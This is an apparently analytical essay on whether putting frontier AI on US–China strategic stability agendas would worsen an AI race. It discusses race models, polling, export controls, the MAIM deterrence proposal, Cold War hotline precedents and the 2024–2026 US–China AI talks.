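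Katzke and Futerman may be too optimistic about verifying compliance with an agreement. They think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI, so governments could limit the project without policing the whole industry. That is harder to believe when the companies closest to superintelligence are approaching it by improving products they already sell.

### What happens when rivals know more

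Defenders of talks promise more transparency, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that transparency can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so a team can raise its score by choosing less safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

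A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if every team responded as well as it could to the others.

They compared three situations. The teams may know nobody's capability, including their own, which is less strange than it sounds, because a company can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Each team may know only its own capability, or all of them may know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

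| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| ***e* = 0.5, µ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| ***e* = 0.5, µ = 0.4** | 60% | 82% | 73% |

In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When every team's capability is known, the leader cuts safety until the second-place team would no longer gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 70%, and halving enmity lowers it to 40%. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the most risk, but they seldom win if skill matters.

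For talks, the change from the second column to the third matters most. In the top row, the risk rises from 33% to 42% when two bitter rivals reveal their capabilities to each other. If the same talks also halve their enmity, the risk falls to 23%. The break-even point is an enmity of about 0.76, so talks that reveal everyone's capabilities have to reduce enmity by roughly a quarter to avoid raising the risk. Security framing would probably increase enmity, which raises the risk in every version of the model where there is any risk to begin with.

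But the teams in this model can't agree to stop, and somebody always wins. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that agreements could get the teams out of the trap, and that secrecy can prevent the trust such agreements need. Their result also concerns only information about who is ahead. An American official who warns Beijing that an AI system has malfunctioned reveals little about that, so the result is no reason to oppose an incident channel. It does count against the War on the Rocks proposal for limited monitoring, which would warn each country of a leap by the other. A country that learned it was just ahead of its rival might respond by testing less.

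### How long a lead lasts

Much of this information is public anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by law professor Gilad Abiri, collects figures on the gap between American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

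China caught up even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and, in 2024, $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing gap to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs. Between November 2022 and October 2024, for instance, the price of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Abiri argues that if leads last only months, a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead accepts lasting risks for a brief advantage.

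These figures exaggerate the convergence somewhat. When two models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still much better at harder work. The figures also stop in early 2025, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Abiri accepts that the bargain could be rational if even a short lead brought decisive benefits. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI had begun to speed up its own development, as Aschenbrenner expected in "Situational Awareness".

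Short leads have two opposite effects on step 3. In the game of restraint, a lead that soon disappears is a smaller prize, so officials who understood this would need less trust to hold back. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. American politicians have mostly taken the second view. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without European-style regulation.

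### Race talk and policy

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to study the language of an AI race. They separated the risks of calling AI development a race from the risks of actually racing. The dangers they considered included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. But they also observed that the talk reflected real changes, as companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

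Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how companies have used the story since then. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a proposed safety law, SB 1047, would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by size instead of by how people used them.

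Lobbyists like to invoke a race with China, but that doesn't show that the argument works, and officials have used it to support opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted China's access to advanced chips to win the race. Some of Trump's advisers wanted to sell China more chips for the same reason, since they defined winning as getting the world to use American technology. Talk of a race can't explain which policy each administration chose, though it may explain why both found it so hard to propose slowing down.

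Step 3 also needs evidence that one country's language changes what its rival does. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening line of America's new AI Action Plan, which announced a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Critics predict this effect, but the anecdote is one person's account of other people's difficulties.

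The same article contains some evidence against step 3. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. As of May 2026, Beijing had made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led drive for AGI would need. Transformer cites this to show that the race is partly a fiction and warns that it could become real. But Americans had by then been talking about a race for almost nine years, which suggests that talk alone would start a Chinese state programme slowly, if at all.

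Actions seem to have had more effect. According to Abiri, after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power through the cloud and put more effort into their own technology. The United States acted for its own safety, and Chinese companies responded by becoming less dependent on it, much as Jervis would have expected. A diplomatic agenda doesn't deprive the other side of anything, so it would probably provoke a weaker response.

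### Experiments and polls

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report published in January 2019, tested race language on the public. Researchers told every American in the sample that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. They then randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official and urged America to invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

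Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and cooperating with China, even if America gave up some of its advantages. The nationalist article made little difference to either rating. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, while Hawking's had little effect.

The message closest to security framing did almost nothing, but this counts less against the critics than it first appears to, because even the people who read no article had just learned that an arms race was under way. The experiment therefore shows that more nationalism adds little once people have heard about the race, and it can't show what the idea of a race does by itself. It does suggest that a warning about the race can reduce support for it, as in the game when officials come to fear racing. Framing can also change opinions about AI in other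 areas. In a randomised experiment with 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating it.

News about a rival may matter more than framing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in which 39% supported developing AI weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked respondents to suppose that another country was building them. The second question changed the facts as well as the mood, so the rise mostly shows that people want to match a rival's weapons.

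Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found something similar in the laboratory. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the data did not support the preregistered prediction about different levels of risk.

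If falling behind makes people reckless, then mistaken beliefs about who is ahead could be dangerous. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, although many weren't sure. A dialogue that corrected this mistake might calm Americans, but it would alarm the Chinese if they learned that they were further behind than they had thought.

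Polls also suggest that the public isn't demanding an AI race regardless of the consequences. In the same Pew survey, 43% of Americans called it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, on a different question, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about leading in it, but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND inferred that this worry comes from rivalry with China in general.

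When Change Research asked voters to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter AI rules even at the risk of losing the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Support for international cooperation is weaker. The survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation of AI, and that Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Respondents in Britain, Germany, India, Brazil and South Africa preferred international regulation.

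All these studies tested members of the public. The people who would attend a strategic stability dialogue, or read its papers, have access to intelligence reports and have their careers to consider, so they may react differently.

### Profit and power

Frontier AI might have developed just as fast if no politician had mentioned China. In the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed weaker safeguards if competitors dropped theirs. By 2025 companies were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks to examine a model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Brundage attributes part of this change to companies having more practice at testing and part to competition, and the competitors were mostly other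 American companies.

Spending is also evidence that the race is mainly commercial. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. American private investment in AI in 2024 was about sixty times that year's request. The Pentagon's figure may leave out secret programmes and spending by other agencies, but these would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

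AI may also be a real source of power, however it is framed. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes the contest between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post". If that is right, framing didn't create the extra value of winning in the game above. Officials would have noticed it anyway, and leaving AI off an agenda wouldn't make them forget it. *Analysing the US-China AI Cold War Narrative*, by contrast, traces the idea of an AI cold war largely to officials and pundits who treat the technology as a key to national security.

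It is hard to tell from history which of these explanations is right, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the chip restrictions. Either event could have caused a rise in spending in 2023.

Better evidence would come from periods when the language changed but the technology and the market did not. If framing matters, classified budgets should grow and safety testing should shrink by more than commercial trends would predict after a government starts to describe AI as a matter of survival. If commerce is the main cause, companies' release dates should track their competitors' releases much more closely than government speeches. Researchers could also give serving officials in both countries the same facts about a rival's new model, presented to some as a trade issue and to others as a threat to the nation, and ask what they would recommend. If a regular dialogue took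 up AI on a date fixed long in advance, researchers could compare both governments' behaviour before and after, with less risk that a crisis had caused both the meeting and the change.

### Whether the race is the main danger

Experts disagree about how much it would matter if security framing sped up the race. Brundage thinks the pace is the problem, because AI is hard to make safe and competition tempts companies and governments to skip safety work. Brundage's worries include a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious damage before any human can step in.

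Kreps thinks the greater danger is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else has. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position from 1945 to 1962, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period, and advanced AI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which by late 2026 looked much too long. If the dangerous period will be short anyway, there is less reason to shorten it further by racing faster.

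Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power. A secret race would have the speed that worries Brundage without the clarity that Kreps hopes for. So if step 2 of the objection is right about secrecy, critics of security framing can draw on both Brundage and Kreps. Neither argues against talks, however, and Brundage recommends that countries carry out joint safety research, visit each other's laboratories and give notice before releasing major models.

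The other contributors to the Perry World House volume focus more on how AI could affect the nuclear balance. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI could change it much. An attacker would have to destroy every enemy missile at the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country with a huge lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. Karl Mueller of RAND replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could start a war even if Fearon was right. Talks that persuaded both governments of Fearon's view would reduce the apparent value of winning the AI race, and nuclear officials are better placed than trade officials to judge whether his view is correct.

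Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe go back to Jervis's second condition. They think ordinary arms control won't work for AI because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety procedures. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and keep other suppliers out of the market. This would ease the security dilemma without slowing anyone down, but only if armed forces agreed to mark their own systems.

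## The reply that frontier AI is already a security matter

The objection assumes that putting frontier AI on a nuclear agenda would change how governments treat it. Defenders of talks reply that governments made AI a security matter years ago through export rules, military contracts and classified orders, without diplomats first putting it on an agenda (R1). Removing AI from every strategic stability dialogue would leave those measures in force (R2). It would only stop nuclear rivals from talking about a technology that both are building into their armed forces.

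### American policy since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. Its reasons were largely military. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), China was using this technology to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

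A year later the department closed some gaps. It added a second measure of chip performance, so that designers could not get around the first, and required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. In 2022 officials had talked mostly about chips and supercomputers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes advanced AI as a national security concern because it could improve military planning, electronic warfare and the interception of signals.

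The most recent rule came out on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It is meant to stop buyers from evading the export controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The title uses "super intelligence" where earlier releases used "artificial intelligence" because Trump ordered the change in September, according to a White House fact sheet.

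Presidents have made the same case more broadly. In October 2024 Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which warned that losing America's technological edge would greatly harm the country's security. Donald Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it, he promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He told agencies to give soldiers and intelligence officers the newest commercial models without delay, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. According to a White House fact sheet, the Pentagon had already agreed with eight leading AI companies to run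 their systems on its classified networks.

### Britain and China

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and study criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he warned in a statement to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

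The new name therefore covers accidents and loss of control as well as hostile states. The AI Security Institute is now in the Cabinet Office, a civilian department, according to the government's page on the institute. In October 2026 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, joined the Cabinet Office in announcing the measures in its *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Britain has involved its intelligence services more closely in AI policy without giving the armed forces control of it.

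China linked AI to strategic stability in December 2021, when it warned in a position paper on military AI of miscalculation, escalation and damage to "global strategic balance and stability", a passage Lonergan quotes. It is therefore hard to argue that an agenda item in 2026 would introduce Beijing to the idea. But the paper covered only military AI, so it supports the narrow proposal on nuclear command better than the broad one on frontier models. China's latest five-year plan, which calls for seizing the commanding heights of science and technology, also covers commercial AI, but mostly as a source of national strength.

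The political scientist Jinghan Zeng examined this language in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). Zeng argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise domestic groups, including local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Chinese leaders find this easy because the country has long been anxious about falling behind in technology, and rivalry with other great powers makes it easier. Zeng also warned that the approach could undermine Beijing's own goals for AI.

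Zeng's account supports R2, since a government that uses security language to mobilize its own officials and companies will not stop just because American diplomats avoid the subject. But it also helps critics, because if rivalry makes that language more persuasive in China, Washington's actions still have some influence on how far securitization goes.

The word "security" also covers more in Beijing than in Washington. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. Since 2014, Xi's official doctrine has centred on "political security", meaning above all the party's hold on power. Rules in force since August 2023 accordingly require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

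The reply that frontier AI is already a security matter is complicated by the fact that the American and Chinese governments can both call it one while protecting different things. An American general worries that China will use AI to find submarines faster. A Chinese official may worry about the American military too, but also about a chatbot that tells students what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. A strategic stability dialogue could address submarine detection, but it could do nothing about the chatbot, and American negotiators would not want it to.

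### "Superintelligence Strategy"

The fullest plan that takes security competition as given is "Superintelligence Strategy", which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks leads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Schmidt used to run Google and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The plan combines deterrence between great powers, measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, and investment in American chips and drones.

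Hendrycks and his co-authors call the deterrence part of their strategy "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence. China fears that America might use the system to dominate it or might lose control of the system. China may be unable to catch up in time, but it can hack the data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. American leaders know this, so they have little to gain from racing to build a superintelligence. China faces the same threat and is restrained by it too. They believe that this already describes the position of the AI powers, whether or not their governments recognise it.

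Katzke and Futerman had cited the same danger, that a country falling behind might attack, as a reason not to race. MAIM would make threatening such an attack a deliberate policy. Hendrycks said in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* that America should develop its ability to carry out cyberattacks on data centres "as a deterrent". To keep the threats from causing a war by accident, the plan would have each side explain in advance what it would respond to and how, build data centres far from cities, and accept some monitoring of its computing facilities.

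The plan is less hostile to China than its use of deterrence suggests. It would control the spread of AI by tracking chips to stop smuggling, perhaps with features that report a chip's location, but Hendrycks said the purpose was not to shut out other superpowers. He thought the United States might even work with China to keep AI from terrorists. He also thought that cutting China off from chips completely could give it a reason to invade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

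Critics of MAIM have focused on what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a single event that satellites can detect, and everyone agrees on what it means. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual, happens inside ordinary commercial data centres, and may depend on a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. A government could start a war over new office software if it attacks early, but may wait too long if it holds out for certainty. Sabotage might also only delay a project, since a company can keep copies of its model elsewhere.

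Supporters can answer that rivals could agree on a clearer trigger, such as letting AI systems do AI research without humans. But commercial competition is already pushing the leading companies towards that point, and a foreign government would have to decide whether their success was a bid for world domination. The arrangement could also fail Acton's test of crisis stability, because if each country can disable the other's best project and expects the other to try, both have a reason to act first.

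MAIM shows that people who start from security competition can end up wanting contact between rivals, since two governments can't explain their red lines or monitor each other's computers without talking. It is weaker evidence that frontier AI is already a security matter, because Hendrycks and his co-authors were urging governments to treat frontier AI as seriously as a defence programme, which would have been unnecessary if governments already did.

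### A race with few rules

Defenders of talks describe the race as unmanaged. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) makes that case in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, where he describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. His list of what might slow them includes shortages of chips, electricity, engineers and capital, but not American regulation. The federal centre that tests frontier models has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson thinks is less than a top laboratory pays a senior researcher.

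He concludes that the two superpowers should negotiate AI arms control now. He argues that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits in the Cold War until its missile forces had caught up, but he thinks China has a reason to negotiate early because it is behind and may fear an American cyberattack. He warns that China might otherwise act first, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a step towards controlling its chip factories.

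Ferguson's claim about regulation is too strong when applied to the companies. When he published the paper on 2 June, California's law on frontier developers had been in force for five months. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its access directive. But Ferguson was right that the administration generally prefers not to regulate. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Ferguson's claim holds up better for the race between the superpowers, since no treaty limits what either may train.

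The paper also contains evidence that critics of securitization could use. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator, and to stop states from regulating AI development, partly because of its "key foreign policy and national security implications". Officials were using security as a reason for fewer rules. So R1 may help explain why the race is unmanaged, and a defender of talks who cites both facts has to explain why treating AI even more as a security matter would now lead to the race being better managed.

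### Room for more

R1 is plainly true if it means that governments regard frontier AI as important to national security, but it is less clearly true in the Copenhagen School's sense. The Commerce Department made its chip rules under an export control law that Congress passed in 2018 and invited public comments on them, which is ordinary politics even if the subject is weapons. The June access directive and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic come closer to exceptional measures, though a court struck down part of the blacklisting.

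Governments that accept R1 also differ a good deal in how they treat frontier AI as a security matter. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put safety testing and international rules alongside military advantage. The Trump White House's 2026 memorandum gave testing and rules much less room.

| | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
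|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Lead the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Gain a lasting advantage over all adversaries |
| Testing | A civilian institute leads voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models | Defence and intelligence agencies draft test methods for national security systems |
| Foreign researchers | Attracting them is a security priority | No provision in the public text |
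| Other countries | Develop global norms with allies and partners | Share findings about threats from foreign AI with allies and partners |

The table compares only two memoranda, both with classified annexes, and doesn't cover the rest of American policy. The civilian testing centre, for example, still exists. Even so, AI was already a security matter in 2024, but it did not follow that little could change. Policy could probably change further, since the US government has not taken over an AI company or made frontier research secret by default, as it did with atomic research in 1946.

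In the game of restraint, the effect of talks depends on the starting value of *w*, the extra value that officials place on winning because they think the nation's fate depends on it. When each state is 70% sure that the other will hold back, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing is worth 2.7 + 0.7*w*. If *w* starts at 0.1, racing is worth 2.77 and both states hold back. If talks then raise *w* by just 0.05 without building any trust, racing becomes worth 2.805 and both states race. If *w* starts at 0.5, both states are already racing, and another 0.05 makes no difference.

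R1 shows only that *w* is above zero. To prove that talks would do no harm, defenders need the stronger claim that governments have already securitized AI so completely that a little more cannot matter. But a higher *w* also means that talks would have to build more trust to slow the race, which makes restraint harder to achieve. Defenders who promise only a hotline can accept this, since a hotline is useful during a race. It is a more serious problem for those who hope for limits, as Ferguson does.

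### Describing and doing

The word "already" raises another difficulty, because people who describe an issue as a security matter may help to make it one. Jef Huysmans has pointed out that this creates a dilemma for scholars, who can spread security language even by criticizing it. R1 has the same problem. If enough analysts tell a minister that every serious government treats AI as a weapon, the minister has a reason to treat it that way too.

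In "Superintelligence Strategy", for example, Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the great powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects, and they advise America to prepare for it. If American officials take the advice, Chinese officials will have more reason to prepare as well, and the paper's description will become more accurate.

This effect has limits. An export rule that stops a shipment of chips alarms Beijing more than articles about the rule do, and it would be absurd to ask analysts to ignore such rules for fear of making things worse. The effect therefore supports only a modest point about wording. Readers can check the claim that "the Commerce Department restricts chip sales for military reasons," but in accepting that "AI is a national security issue" they may also accept a conclusion about who should be in charge.

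### One government's policy and a joint agenda

Most of the documents behind R1 are unilateral government decisions. A strategic stability agenda needs the consent of at least two governments, which could change its effects in either direction.

A joint agenda may last longer than Biden's memorandum, which Trump could cancel with one sentence because it was an internal American order. A president who wanted to drop AI from a standing dialogue with China would have to explain the decision to Beijing and to the American officials whose jobs had come to depend on the meetings. Critics can reasonably fear that such an agenda would make it harder for a new government to stop treating AI as a security matter.

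A joint agenda can also restrain what each government does alone. A rival has no say in what follows when a country declares AI vital to its survival, but if the two agree that some uses of AI endanger both, each has accepted that the other has legitimate fears. This is closer to what Wæver saw in the détente of the 1970s. The record of chip rules and memoranda can't show which effect would be larger, because none of those decisions came from an agreement between rivals.

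Defenders therefore can't treat a dialogue as just another security policy. But critics make a similar mistake if they assume from the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that a negotiated agenda would have the same effect.

### What silence can do

R2 is stronger. A government can desecuritize an issue for its own public by moving it to a civilian department or letting an emergency law expire, but it cannot do this for its rival. Whether China treats AI as a threat depends on speakers and audiences in China. Even if American diplomats never mentioned AI in a nuclear meeting, Chinese officials could still see it as a threat because of US chip export rules.

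Chinese officials would also have heard the speeches. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI acceleration strategy" to create an "AI-first warfighting force". Ferguson asks what impression such plans make on China, and quotes an article in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for more work on preventing risks from frontier technologies and for "special protection of national strategic assets". Avoiding the subject in one meeting would do little to offset such announcements, and Chinese officials might even take it as a sign that Washington had something to hide.

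To reassure its rival, a state would have to change something the rival could see, such as an export rule, a deployment or a military budget. It could do that without talks, but talks would make it easier to get something in return. Keeping AI off the agenda, as critics propose, would do less to desecuritize it than any of these changes.

Critics have a stronger case when they recommend civilian channels, because R2 doesn't address that recommendation. R2 also doesn't settle whether keeping frontier AI off strategic stability agendas might at least avoid making matters worse. Even if leaving it off wouldn't undo the securitization that has already happened, that is no reason to add it when doing so could cause further harm.

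### R1 and R2 without R3

Together, R1 and R2 answer one version of the objection, in which frontier AI is an ordinary commercial technology until diplomats raise it at a nuclear meeting. The American memoranda make that view untenable in late 2026. Most of the harms of treating AI as a security matter would occur even without a dialogue, so critics now have to identify the additional harm that a dialogue would cause.

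But R1 and R2 give no reason to hold the dialogue. Proving both would show only that talks might be nearly harmless, which is also true of talks that achieve nothing. Even a small additional harm would then be enough to decide against them. The case for talks rests entirely on R3, the claim that they make the race safer, and no export rule or presidential memorandum can establish that.

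## What the US–China talks on AI show

No nuclear powers are known to have held a strategic stability dialogue on frontier AI, so nobody can directly test R3, the claim that talks make the race safer. The closest case is the US–China talks that began in Geneva in 2024 and led to an agreement in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents. Supporters of such a channel often cite two Cold War measures as precedents.

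### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent his coded reports home by Western Union, which collected them from the embassy by bicycle messenger. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and were harder to mistranslate.

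The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the fighting. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war.

But the hotline did not limit the weapons either country could build. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, and the first limits on long-range missiles came nine years after the hotline.

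The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with the danger of American and Soviet warships shadowing each other at close range. In 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Each navy had to give several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping, and officers met every year to go through complaints. Those meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped. The agreement did not restrict how many ships either navy built, how it armed them or where it sent them.

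Both measures support R3 in its modest form, in which talks prevent accidents without slowing anyone down. Neither seems to have sped up the arms race, which is weak evidence against step 3. But militaries controlled missiles and warships long before these talks, so the two cases can't show what happens to a technology that is still mostly commercial. The naval agreement even relied on practices that critics of securitization distrust. Admirals ran the yearly meetings and kept them out of the news, which made it easier to discuss mistakes frankly.

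### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The delegations issued no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

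The two presidents achieved more in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi agreed to this four months after China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States. A narrow statement about AI thus succeeded when wider nuclear talks could not, which gives some support to the idea that nuclear diplomacy can make progress through AI.

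The presidents did not define human control or offer any way to check it. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who considered the statement an important point of agreement but also saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into their nuclear systems. A country can do that and still keep its promise, because a person can make the final decision using information that a machine has selected and summarised.

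### How the Treasury came to lead

AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety but gave few details, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Anthropic had released its Mythos model the month before, and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed officials in both countries.

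Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's department was already helping the 11 largest American banks repair flaws that such models might find. Bessent was also the main American negotiator on trade with China. During the summit he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026). He said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* adds that he wanted to base the rules on American practices and values and then spread them worldwide.

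Bessent's reasoning complicates R3, because if Washington can negotiate only while it leads, it has to keep racing to keep the talks going. His language also grew more alarming as the talks approached. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. This warning comes closer to a securitizing move than most talk of a race, and it came from the head of a civilian department who was about to lead civilian talks.

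On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Greer said they had kept export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Lower-level officials continued meeting the next day.

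Four days after the New York meeting, China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but diplomats and national security staff ran that round. Both governments have since moved the subject to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

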